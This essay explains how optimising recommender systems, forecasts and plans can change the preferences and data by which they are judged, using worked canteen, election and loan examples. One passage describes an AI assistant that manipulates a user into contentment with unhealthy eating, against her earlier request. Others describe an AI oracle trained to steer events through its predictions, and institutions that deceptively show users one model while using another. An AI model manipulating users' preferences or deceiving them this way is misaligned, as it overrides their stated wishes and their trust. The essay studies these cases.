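# When optimising human behaviour changes the preferences that define the optimum

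## What the loop is, shown in a small example

The people who run music services, news feeds, online shops and planning offices usually judge what they offer by whether it gives people what they want. This standard works well when the offers do not change what people want, but often they do. Listeners grow to like the music they hear, and diners the food they eat. The system then helps to produce the preferences by which its managers judge it, so a high satisfaction score no longer shows that people got what they would otherwise have wanted. Machine learning, economics and philosophy each have a literature on this problem, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for a joint field to study how AI systems in particular change what people want.

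### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of options. For example, Ann prefers soup to salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, "subjective" because it belongs to somebody and "comparative" because it compares one thing with another.

Behaviour is what the person does, and it can be a poor guide to the ranking. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a dinner guest named Erna sees one last apple in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, but someone who watched only the actual dinner would conclude that she does not care for apples. Some economists avoid this difficulty by defining preference as a pattern of choices, a proposal that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, but then any change in behaviour is a change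 in preference and the two can't be distinguished. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, offers a more useful test. An institution can alter what people do through its incentives and constraints alone, whereas a changed preference persists in other settings. A diner who eats fish because the canteen has nothing else has changed her behaviour, but if she starts cooking fish at home, her preference has probably changed too.

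Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Philosophers and economists variously identify it with material conditions, getting what one wants, or a mental state such as happiness. Only the second view ties welfare directly to preferences, and its defenders rarely count every preference. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025), for example, defends a version that counts informed preferences. So even if the diners got what they wanted, it takes a further argument to show that they are better off.

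An objective function is the formula whose value a planner or algorithm tries to maximise, such as the number of clicks or contented diners. The optimum is the option that scores highest on it, so changing the function may change which option is the optimum.

Endogenous preferences are preferences that a system helps to produce and that people then use to judge it. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, preferences help to determine economic outcomes, and the structure of society in turn affects preferences. Bowles traces the opposite assumption, that society does not shape preferences, to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to picture men springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another.

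### Four steps

A recommender system, the software that picks songs, posts or products for each user, shows the loop plainly.

1. The service observes people. It records what they play, click on, buy or rate.
2. It infers from those records what each person wants.
3. It acts on the inference and puts the estimated favourites in front of them.
4. The exposure changes what they want, so the next round of records describes people whom the last round has partly shaped.

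The first three steps are ordinary engineering. Everything unusual comes from the fourth, and there the evidence needs some care. Franklin and colleagues argue that preference and behaviour cause each other, so that a system which nudges people to consume something can start a runaway feedback loop. Bowles thinks that people pick up most preferences roughly as they pick up an accent, often without intending to, and that likings which begin with mere exposure can become lasting reasons for action. He also concedes that few of the effects he attributes to economic institutions rest on evidence that would win over a confirmed sceptic. (A related problem, performative prediction, arises when a forecast changes the outcomes that it forecasts.)

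### A canteen with one dish

Suppose a canteen cooks one dish a day for 100 regular diners. The numbers here are invented. At the start, 55 diners want dish A and 45 want dish B. Each day, 20% of those who wanted the other dish come to want the one served because they have eaten it. The manager asks everybody what they want, counts the answers correctly, and cooks the more popular dish.

A wins the first count, so she serves A. A fifth of the 45 people who wanted B, nine of them, come round, and the next morning 64 diners want A. A fifth of the remaining 36 follow, which makes 71.2 (read the fractions as averages), and after a third serving the figure is 77.0. Each serving leaves 80% of the unpersuaded still unpersuaded, so after *n* servings of A the share that wants A is

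1 − 0.45 × 0.8ⁿ

and after ten servings that comes to about 95%. If she serves B from the start instead, the share that wants B is 1 − 0.55 × 0.8ⁿ, and after ten servings it is about 94%.

| Servings so far | Want A, if she always serves A | Want B, if she always serves B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 94.1% |

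After ten servings, nearly everyone is content under either policy, so a visitor who arrives then cannot tell from final satisfaction which policy was right. A still leads by a point, which is all that remains of a ten-point lead that shrinks by a fifth with every serving. If B grew on people slightly faster, at 25% a day, the B canteen would end at about 97% and beat the A canteen on final satisfaction, even though most diners began by wanting A.

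Adding up satisfaction day by day helps a little. Over ten days, the A canteen serves roughly 800 meals to people who want them, and the B canteen roughly 755. About two thirds of that gap comes from the first four days, when the diners' wants are still close to the original ones. The gap never exceeds 50 meals, however long the canteen stays open. The number of days counted therefore partly determines how much weight the original preferences get, and the arithmetic gives no reason to choose one number over another.

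The preference shift is the change in preferences that the system causes, measured against what they would have been without it. The example assumes that nobody's preferences would change without the canteen. Of the 95 contented diners in the A canteen, 55 wanted A all along and the canteen converted the other 40. In the B canteen, converts are the majority, at 49 of the 94 contented diners.

A vote would not settle the question, because diners in the A canteen would keep A by 95 to 5 and diners in the B canteen would keep B by 94 to 6. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every set of preferences that the person could come to have. A diner who could end up wanting either dish is in that position. In the paper's example, Alice, who has health problems,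 asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request.

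One reply is that nobody's tastes in the canteen have to change. Perhaps the people who wanted B had never tried A and simply learned that it was good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can explain much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. If the diners are only learning, the canteen can solve the problem by letting everyone eat both dishes a few times before asking which they prefer. But the canteen example depends on the stronger assumption that eating A makes people want A whatever they have tasted before, so the order and number of tastings determine the answer. Real diners probably both learn and change their tastes, since habituation does seem to shape food preferences in part.

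Another reply, which may be right, is that A was the correct choice because more people wanted it first. But this requires deciding that the first day's preferences take priority over later ones, and the satisfaction score doesn't determine that. Earlier kitchens had also already influenced what the diners wanted on the first day.

### Bad measurement, gaming and Goodhart's law

Three better-known problems resemble the loop, and a system can have all of them at once. In each, the true target does not change.

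The simplest is misreading people whose preferences are fixed. Franklin and colleagues go through the usual causes. People choose with limited time and knowledge, they do not always report their preferences honestly, and the phrasing of a question can sway their answers. Better measurement is the remedy, at least in principle, but the canteen manager already measures perfectly and it does not help her. Suppose that on the first day she mistakenly swaps the two totals and serves B. If preferences were fixed, the next accurate count would show 55 for A and expose the error. In the canteen, serving B changes people's preferences, so the next accurate count shows 56 for B, and every later count will also put B ahead.

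Gaming is different because it takes intent. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If a school used that number to select pupils, parents would soon acquire books and leave them unread. In the paper's model, one player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, can alter his features at a cost, and does so when acceptance is worth more to him than that cost. Jury's score is the probability that the rule's verdict on the altered features matches the true classification of the original ones, which the alteration does not change. Similarly, in the examples in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023), loan applicants open or close credit cards to raise their scores and students take easier classes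 to raise their grades, but their real qualifications stay the same. A diner who filled in three survey forms for B would be gaming the canteen. The converts are not gaming it, because eating is enough to convert them, even if they don't know that there is a rule.

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) starts from this wording. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the law with two functions. The goal gives the true value of every state of the world, and the metric is the stand-in that a regulator can use. Selecting hard on the metric can make the two diverge because the metric contains noise, extreme states follow different rules from ordinary ones, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric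 and goal, or other people exploit the metric.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example that contrasts with the canteen. The value of a world is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20, with neither quantity below zero. The world starts at *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, so it is worth 6. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, drives beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, which is then the world's total value. We can call the drop from 6 to 4.25 a loss because *x* + *y* is the measure of value both before and after. In the canteen, the measure is the diners' ranking, which has changed by the time anyone makes the comparison.

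The closest example to the loop in Manheim and Garrabrant's catalogue is a wind farm. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. As in the loop, an action changes what guided it, but the planner still wants as much electricity as before. To match the loop, the windmills would have to change how much electricity the planner wanted.

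One could still treat the canteen as a case of Goodhart's law by declaring that the real goal is the preferences of the first day, or good nutrition. Final satisfaction is then one more bad proxy for a fixed goal. This position is coherent, but it gives up current preferences as the standard, and many working systems use that standard. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, generally count engagement such as clicks as the reward. Each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, after any changes that earlier recommendations have made to her preferences.

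### Why feeds and planned economies belong together

A video feed and a central planning office both work out what to supply from what people appear to want (or, in the planner's case, from what the planner thinks they should want), and people then live with the result. Markets shape tastes too. Bowles lists markets, state fiat, gifts, bargaining and family custom as rules that organise production and distribution, and he expects all of them to influence habits, tastes and values. Feeds and plans are easier to study than markets in one way, because somebody has to write down an objective function, or at least try to, so we can ask what maximising it does to the people whose preferences it contains. Plans are harder to study than feeds, because a service can leave some of its users alone and compare them with the rest, while a plan for a whole economy may leave nobody outside it to compare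 with.

Milton Friedman gave economists a respectable reason to take wants as fixed, which was a division of labour that left psychologists to study how wants form. Albert and Hahnel quote him and disagree in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. They think that comparing the welfare properties of different economic systems depends largely on explaining how preferences form. They are right in the canteen example. An economist who took the diners' wants as fixed would forecast that serving B leaves 55 people in 100 wishing for something else, but after ten servings she would find only six.

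## Predictions that change what they predict

The canteen manager changes her diners by feeding them, but a forecaster can change people just by publishing a number. Economists worried about this long before recommender systems existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the modern research, was that people act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their actions change the outcome.

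People's reactions to a prediction can make it false or make it true. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. A prediction that makes itself true is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. Depositors who hear that a sound bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. This kind of error is harder to catch because the bank's failure appears to confirm the rumour.

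### Can a published forecast be correct?

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) took up Morgenstern's problem for prices. They asked when a public prediction would still come true, given that it, unlike a private one, can affect events. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked this about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

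In a hypothetical election, a candidate's supporters grow complacent when the polls look good. If a pollster publishes a forecast that she will win a share *p* of the vote, she wins 0.7 − 0.2*p*. A forecast of 60% produces a result of 58%, and a forecast of 58% produces a result of 58.4%. The forecast and the result agree at 58⅓%.

The general argument doesn't require a formula for how voters react. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100%, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve showing the result for each forecast starts on or above the diagonal, because no result is below 0%, and ends on or below it, because no result is above 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true.

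If the result can jump as the published forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters care only about whether the forecast puts her ahead. If it is above 50%, enough of them stay at home that she gets 45%. Otherwise they turn out and she gets 55%. Every forecast above 50% is then too high and every other forecast is too low, so none is correct.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) tries to refute Simon's version of the proof. One of its objections is that votes come in whole numbers, so the curve is really a staircase. This seems to matter little in a large electorate, where each step is only one vote high. Two other difficulties are more serious. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless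 the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. The bank survives if everybody expects it to survive and fails if everybody expects it to fail. Either forecast would be accurate, so a forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the one in which depositors keep their savings.

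### The Lucas critique

Governments face the same problem when they act on a statistical pattern. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the policy. The textbook example is inflation and unemployment. Unexpectedly high inflation may once have coincided with low unemployment because firms mistook rising prices for rising demand and hired more workers. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, firms and workers come to expect it and build it into prices and wages, and the extra hiring stops. Perdomo considers Lucas's critique a turning point in macroeconomics and sees the old question about public forecasts as central to it.

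Lucas's argument does not require anyone's preferences to change. The workers may behave differently only because their expectations have changed. Many macroeconomists responded by building their models on tastes and technology, which they assumed policy would not change. The canteen manager can't make that assumption, because her policy changes people's tastes.

### Performative prediction

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model does not affect the source of its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* and introduced the terms the field uses. Economists had mostly studied one central forecast for a whole economy, whereas in the new framework a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and those predictions change what people do.

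A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, which the authors write together as θ. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the population of cases that an institution will meet once it uses model θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case z. Performative risk is the average error on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

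θ enters this formula twice, once through the error and once through the population, and this is where the framework departs from the ordinary theory. An institution can lower its risk by fitting people better or by changing them.

Most institutions cope with changing data by retraining. They use the current model θₜ, collect the cases that result, and fit the next model to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss over D(θₜ)

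A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk. The two coincide when people do not react to the model, but when they do react, a model can be one without being the other.

The basic framework assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so using the same model a second time produces the same population as the first time. This simplification does not fit the canteen, where the diners change between the first serving of A and the tenth. Later researchers have extended the framework to populations that depend on the whole history of models.

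### The loan example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell as a bank's forecasts of whether borrowers will repay. Each applicant has a feature *x*, which is +1 for the safer group and −1 for the riskier one. The bank's forecast of repayment is

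1/2 + θx

and the true probability of repayment is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

Here μ is the difference that would exist between the groups even without the forecast, and ε is the strength of the reaction to the forecast. For example, the bank might charge people with poor forecasts a higher interest rate, which would make it harder for them to repay.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a bank that starts with θ = 0 forecasts 50% for everyone and observes repayment rates of 70% and 30%. The best fit to those data is θ = 0.2. Once the bank uses that model, the rates move to 75% and 25%, so the next fit is 0.25, and the one after that is 0.2625. Each new value is μ + ε times the old one, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267, where the forecasts exactly match the repayment rates.

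However, they are not the most accurate forecasts available. The average squared error is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

| θ | Forecast (safer, riskier) | Actual repayment | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| 0.267 (stable point) | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (performative optimum) | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

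At the performative optimum, the bank's predictions are off by ten percentage points for both groups. Its error is still lower, because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the difference larger, and people who repay 80% or 20% of the time are easier to predict than people who repay 76.7% or 23.3% of the time. The exaggeration adds 0.01 to the squared error, but the unavoidable error from randomness in who repays falls from 0.179 to 0.160.

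If the bank kept retraining as usual, it would lose this advantage. Fitting a new model to the data from θ = 0.4 gives 0.3, the next round gives 0.275, and further rounds return the bank to the stable point.

### When retraining settles down

The loan sequence converges because applicants react only mildly. Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition in terms of three quantities.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population moves when θ changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far.
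- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum on how sharply the error curve bends around its lowest point. When γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly.
- Smoothness, β, is a maximum on how much a change in the data can tilt the error curve and so pull its lowest point sideways.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, each round leaves a quarter of the distance, so it shrinks from 0.267 to 0.067 to 0.017.

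Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The forecaster predicts 1 and sees 0, then predicts 0 and sees 1, and keeps alternating forever. This example has no stable point, for the same reason as the election with the complacent supporters.

When people react weakly, any stable point lies close to any performative optimum, provided that the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast as the data change. An institution that simply retrains then gives up little accuracy. The original paper could not establish how often real populations react that weakly, because its credit-scoring experiment used real data on borrowers but an assumed rule for how they would respond.

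### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the fact that θ appears twice in the performative risk to separate learning from steering. Suppose an institution currently uses model φ and considers switching to θ. The performative risk of θ is its error on today's population, D(φ), plus the change in that error when the population shifts to D(θ). The institution can lower the first term by learning, which means fitting today's population better, and the second by steering, which means moving people to where the model's error is smaller.

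Moving from 0.267 to 0.4 helps the bank only by steering the applicants. On the data the bank already has, the new model's error is higher, at 0.197 against 0.179. The applicants' reaction then lowers the error by 0.027, which more than offsets the increase. An analyst who compared the models only on past data would reject the better one and have no way of knowing that it was better.

This makes the optimum hard to find. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that an institution can check whether a model is stable using only the data from that model, by refitting it and seeing whether anything changes. To confirm a performative optimum, the institution has to know how each alternative model would do on the population it would produce. In practice, that means running experiments on people or relying on a theory of how they respond.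 Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, suggest that a content platform that can steer behaviour could reward video makers for consistency, to make their audiences easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to raise engagement.

The training method also affects which predictions a model learns to make. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study an AI oracle that can influence the world through its predictions. The oracle is scored by a rule that would reward honest probabilities if its predictions had no influence. A stop-gradient tells the training software to ignore one route by which a change in the model would affect the score. If the software ignores the effect of predictions on events, training leads towards predictions that come true, much as retraining leads the bank to 0.267. If the software takes that effect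 into account, training can lead to the kind of exaggeration that the bank gains from.

A bank could reduce its prediction error further by lying. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider an institution that shows people one model and uses another. In the loan example, suppose the bank publishes forecasts of 100% for the safer group and 0% for the riskier one. Actual repayment moves to 82.5% and 17.5%, and the bank privately predicts those figures, so its error falls to about 0.144. The paper proves that, in general, institutions can gain from such a mismatch. It also finds that people remain poorly protected when the institution limits its deception to protect its reputation or keep users.

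None of this shows that anyone's preferences have changed. A borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate has changed her behaviour, but she may want to repay as much as before. The distribution map describes the data that people generate under each model, but does not identify what caused the data to change. Perdomo and colleagues include recommendations that shape preferences among their examples, but establishing a preference shift would require further evidence, such as Bowles's test of whether the new behaviour persists in other settings.

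### How much a firm can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for a firm's ability to steer participants. Each change that the firm could make to its algorithm has an average effect, which is the difference between a participant's data with and without the change, averaged over all participants. Performative power is the largest of these averages, so an experiment with a single change gives a lower limit.

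Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain from steering. A firm with none can do no better than learn from current data, and the paper compares it to a seller who has to accept the market price. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopolist has the most power, and personalised predictions add to it. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users can leave. A planning office whose citizens have no other supplier seems closer to the monopolist.

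The measurements so far concern the order in which platforms display items. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner reuse an earlier estimate from search advertising, in which the top slot drew 21% more clicks than the one below it. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results in the background. From tens of thousands of clicks, they estimated that consistently ranking a site lower could distort the traffic at the top position by as much as 66%.

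Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report what this could mean for a single website, using some assumed figures. In their example, Google supplies 80% of the site's search referrals, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They reduce the 66% effect by a fifth to allow for time spent in second place. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30%, the share of the site's traffic that Google could influence, which is a lot of power over a competitor's business. But a click on the top result is weak evidence of what the user will want next month, so these experiments measure influence on behaviour but not preference shift.

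### Stability without continuity

Real institutions often violate the continuity assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect on a student.

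Perdomo had already shown in 2025 that a forecaster can handle such jumps when predictions affect only outcomes, not people's recorded features. If the forecaster may randomise, an efficient procedure finds calibrated forecasts however people react. Calibration means, for instance, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

Farina and Perdomo allow predictions to affect features too. They use a no-regret learning procedure, whose average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The institution keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable because no single model does noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. Randomising is essential because a single stable model may not exist, and finding one that does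 can be computationally intractable.

The endless alternation between 1 and 0 shows how randomising works and how little it can achieve. If the forecaster switches at random between a number just below one half and a number just above it, the outcome is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and no fixed forecast beats one half. The mixture is nearly stable, but its forecasts are about as informative as a coin toss.

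Perdomo proves that this can happen to calibrated forecasts too. They can pass every test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, while having the largest performative risk of any model under comparison. Suppose every forecast is perfectly self-fulfilling, so that a person given a forecast of *p* succeeds with probability *p*. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated and has a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Forecasts of 100% for everyone and 0% for everyone are also calibrated, and both have zero error, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy is indifferent between universal success and universal failure.

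### Which signals survive retraining

Stability results leave open what a system ends up predicting. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives a hopeful answer for cases in which part of the outcome does not depend on the model. His example is watch time on a video platform. The time people spend on a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. He writes the average outcome as

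αf* + βf

where f* is the stable signal, such as quality, f is the current prediction, and α and β are their strengths. The loan example has this form, with μx as the stable part and ε as the feedback.

Even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, retraining shrinks the initial error in the predictions. Each round keeps only 90% of the previous prediction's deviation from the stable point and takes fresh information about quality from the data, so about a tenth of the initial error is left after 22 rounds. When β is 1 or more, plain retraining no longer converges, but the platform can restore convergence by penalising large predictions or rescaling them after each round. It then recovers the ranking of videos by quality, though not their absolute scores.

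The ranking result shows that feedback does not always drown out the truth, but it also depends on all items responding equally to promotion. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback gives each item a stable score equal to its signal divided by one minus its feedback. Suppose song A has a signal of 0.10 and feedback of 0.5, while song B has a weaker signal of 0.08 and stronger feedback of 0.8. Their stable scores are 0.20 and 0.40, so B ranks higher because it gains more from exposure.

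If preferences are endogenous, there may be no stable signal. In the canteen, the first day's split is the natural candidate, but the manager's own servings change it. Hardt allows the signal to change over time and shows that retraining then follows it to wherever it settles. If listeners' tastes have settled where the service pushed them, retraining will estimate those tastes accurately.

### Accuracy and welfare

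The analysis so far treats accuracy as the aim, but the same gain in accuracy can have very different results for the people concerned. Suppose the bank lends to everybody, varies only the interest rate, and has four applicants in the riskier group for every one in the safer group. The mix doesn't affect the bank's squared error, so 0.4 is still the performative optimum. Of 1,000 borrowers, 380 would repay if the bank gave everyone the same forecast, but only 320 repay at the optimum. With the mix reversed, the same change in the model raises the number from 620 to 680, and the bank's accuracy improves by the same amount.

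A good institution should sometimes want its forecasts to turn out wrong. If a school predicts that a struggling student has a 40% chance of graduating, and then helps her so well that students like her graduate 70% of the time, its prediction was poor because its help worked. Accuracy can also burden the people whose behaviour is being predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, by one measure, performatively optimal rules burden people most under the standard model of how they adapt their features to please a classifier, compared with a broad class of other assumptions about their behaviour.

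The mathematics also allows aims other than accuracy. Perdomo notes that one can replace the error with a loss that directly rewards an outcome such as repayment. A bank that did this would give everyone the same forecast if most applicants were risky, and would exaggerate as much as it could if most were safe. Somebody still has to decide that repayment is the right thing to maximise, and a borrower who keeps up her payments by leaving the heating off all winter would count as a success.

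## How preferences respond to what is offered: models and simulations

To study people's tastes and not only their data, researchers use a response rule, a formula for how a person's preferences change after a service offers her something. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) says that researchers can take this rule from existing research or learn it from data. The best-known rules come from psychology or from opinion dynamics, the study of how people's opinions change as they interact. The same recommendations can make people's tastes converge under one rule and diverge under another.

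### The response rules

Recommender software often describes a person's tastes as a list of numbers, p, with one entry for each feature of the items, such as comedy or violence. It describes each item with a similar list, q. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the person's affinity for the item. In the examples here, affinity runs from −1 (strongest dislike) to 1 (perfect match).

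The simplest rule is attraction towards whatever the service shows. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write it as

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ(q − pₜ)

so each showing moves the person's tastes a fraction γ of the way to the item. The canteen's diners followed this rule as a group, with γ = 0.2. Its psychological basis is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In 1968 C. Goetzinger had somebody attend a university course completely covered by a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later friendly. An experiment closer to online shopping repeatedly showed people pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of a proportion by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention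 to how unfamiliar the product was.

Under biased assimilation, people move towards what they already like and away from what they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, took this rule from research on how opinions polarise:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + ηaₜq, rescaled to length 1

Here aₜ is the person's current affinity for the item and η is the strength of the response. If the affinity is negative, the added term changes sign and pushes her away from the item.

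Satiation works against exposure. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, models boredom as a temporary penalty:

rating = taste for the topic − λ, if the topic came up at least τ times in the last m steps

Curmei and colleagues collect some evidence for this kind of decline. In one experiment, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks. In another, enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Krauth's penalty disappears after a rest, so boredom lowers the rating without changing the underlying taste.

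With reference effects, the response depends on a comparison, for instance with what the person expected. Curmei and colleagues base their version on operant conditioning, the process by which a rat learns to press a button that releases food. People turn towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that disappoints them. A stripped-down formula for this is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ(r − e)(q − pₜ)

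where r is the rating and e is the expected rating. Suppose two viewers would both rate a series 7 out of 10, and after every episode their expectations move halfway to 7. The viewer who expected 5 gets surprises of +2, +1 and +0.5, so the series attracts her in shrinking steps. The viewer who expected 9 gets −2, −1 and −0.5, and the same series puts her off. The psychologists who studied conditioning were describing behaviour, as Curmei and colleagues acknowledge, so applying it to preferences takes an additional assumption.

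The comparison can also be with the person's original opinion. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca used a rule of this kind in 2021 to study the loop between opinions and personalised recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, build on it. The next opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion x₀, the current opinion xₜ and the position u of the recommended content:

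xₜ₊₁ = αx₀ + βxₜ + (1 − α − β)u

The first term acts as an anchor that keeps pulling the person back to where she started.

### One item, different outcomes

Suppose a service shows the same item every time to Ann, who mildly likes it (0.2), and to Ben, who mildly dislikes it (−0.2). For the anchored rule in the table, each person's affinity is used as their opinion, and the item's position is 1.

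| Rule | Person | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (γ = 0.5) | Ann | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Exposure (γ = 0.5) | Ben | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Biased assimilation (η = 1) | Ann | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Biased assimilation (η = 1) | Ben | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.63 | −0.85 | −1 |
| Anchored (α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Ann | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
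| Anchored (α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Ben | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Exposure makes Ann's and Ben's preferences alike, while biased assimilation makes them opposite. The anchor stops the change partway, so they keep some of their original difference.

Satiation can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann would give cookery videos 4 stars and travel videos 3.5, but takes off one star if the same topic came up last time. A service that always offers whatever she would currently rate higher shows her cookery first. Cookery then drops to 3, so it shows travel. After that, cookery is back at 4 and travel is down to 2.5, so it shows cookery again, and so on indefinitely. Her current ranking flips at every step, although her underlying tastes never change.

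### What random exploration does

Services sometimes explore, which means showing random items instead of their best guess. The effect of exploring also depends on the response rule, even though the policy can look neutral. Suppose the service tosses a coin each time to decide whether to show the item from the table or its exact opposite.

Under the exposure rule, Ann's expected affinity halves to 0.1 and then to 0.05, and Ben's shrinks in the same way. Each showing still moves their actual tastes halfway, so these keep changing, but on average they drift to the middle of the catalogue. Random exploration gradually erases their original preferences. With the anchor, they keep three eighths of their starting positions on average.

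Under biased assimilation, the coin makes no difference, and Ann and Ben go through the same numbers as in the table. Ann dislikes the opposite item, so she moves away from it and towards the original one. More varied random content does not prevent polarisation either. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result by Hązła and colleagues that a population still ends up polarised when all its members see the same random content.

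If the response is satiation, exploration changes ratings only temporarily. When cookery and travel videos are chosen by coin toss, Ann's average rating is 3.25 stars, because the topic repeats half the time. That is lower than the 3.75 she averages under strict alternation, but higher than the 3 she gives endless cookery after the first video.

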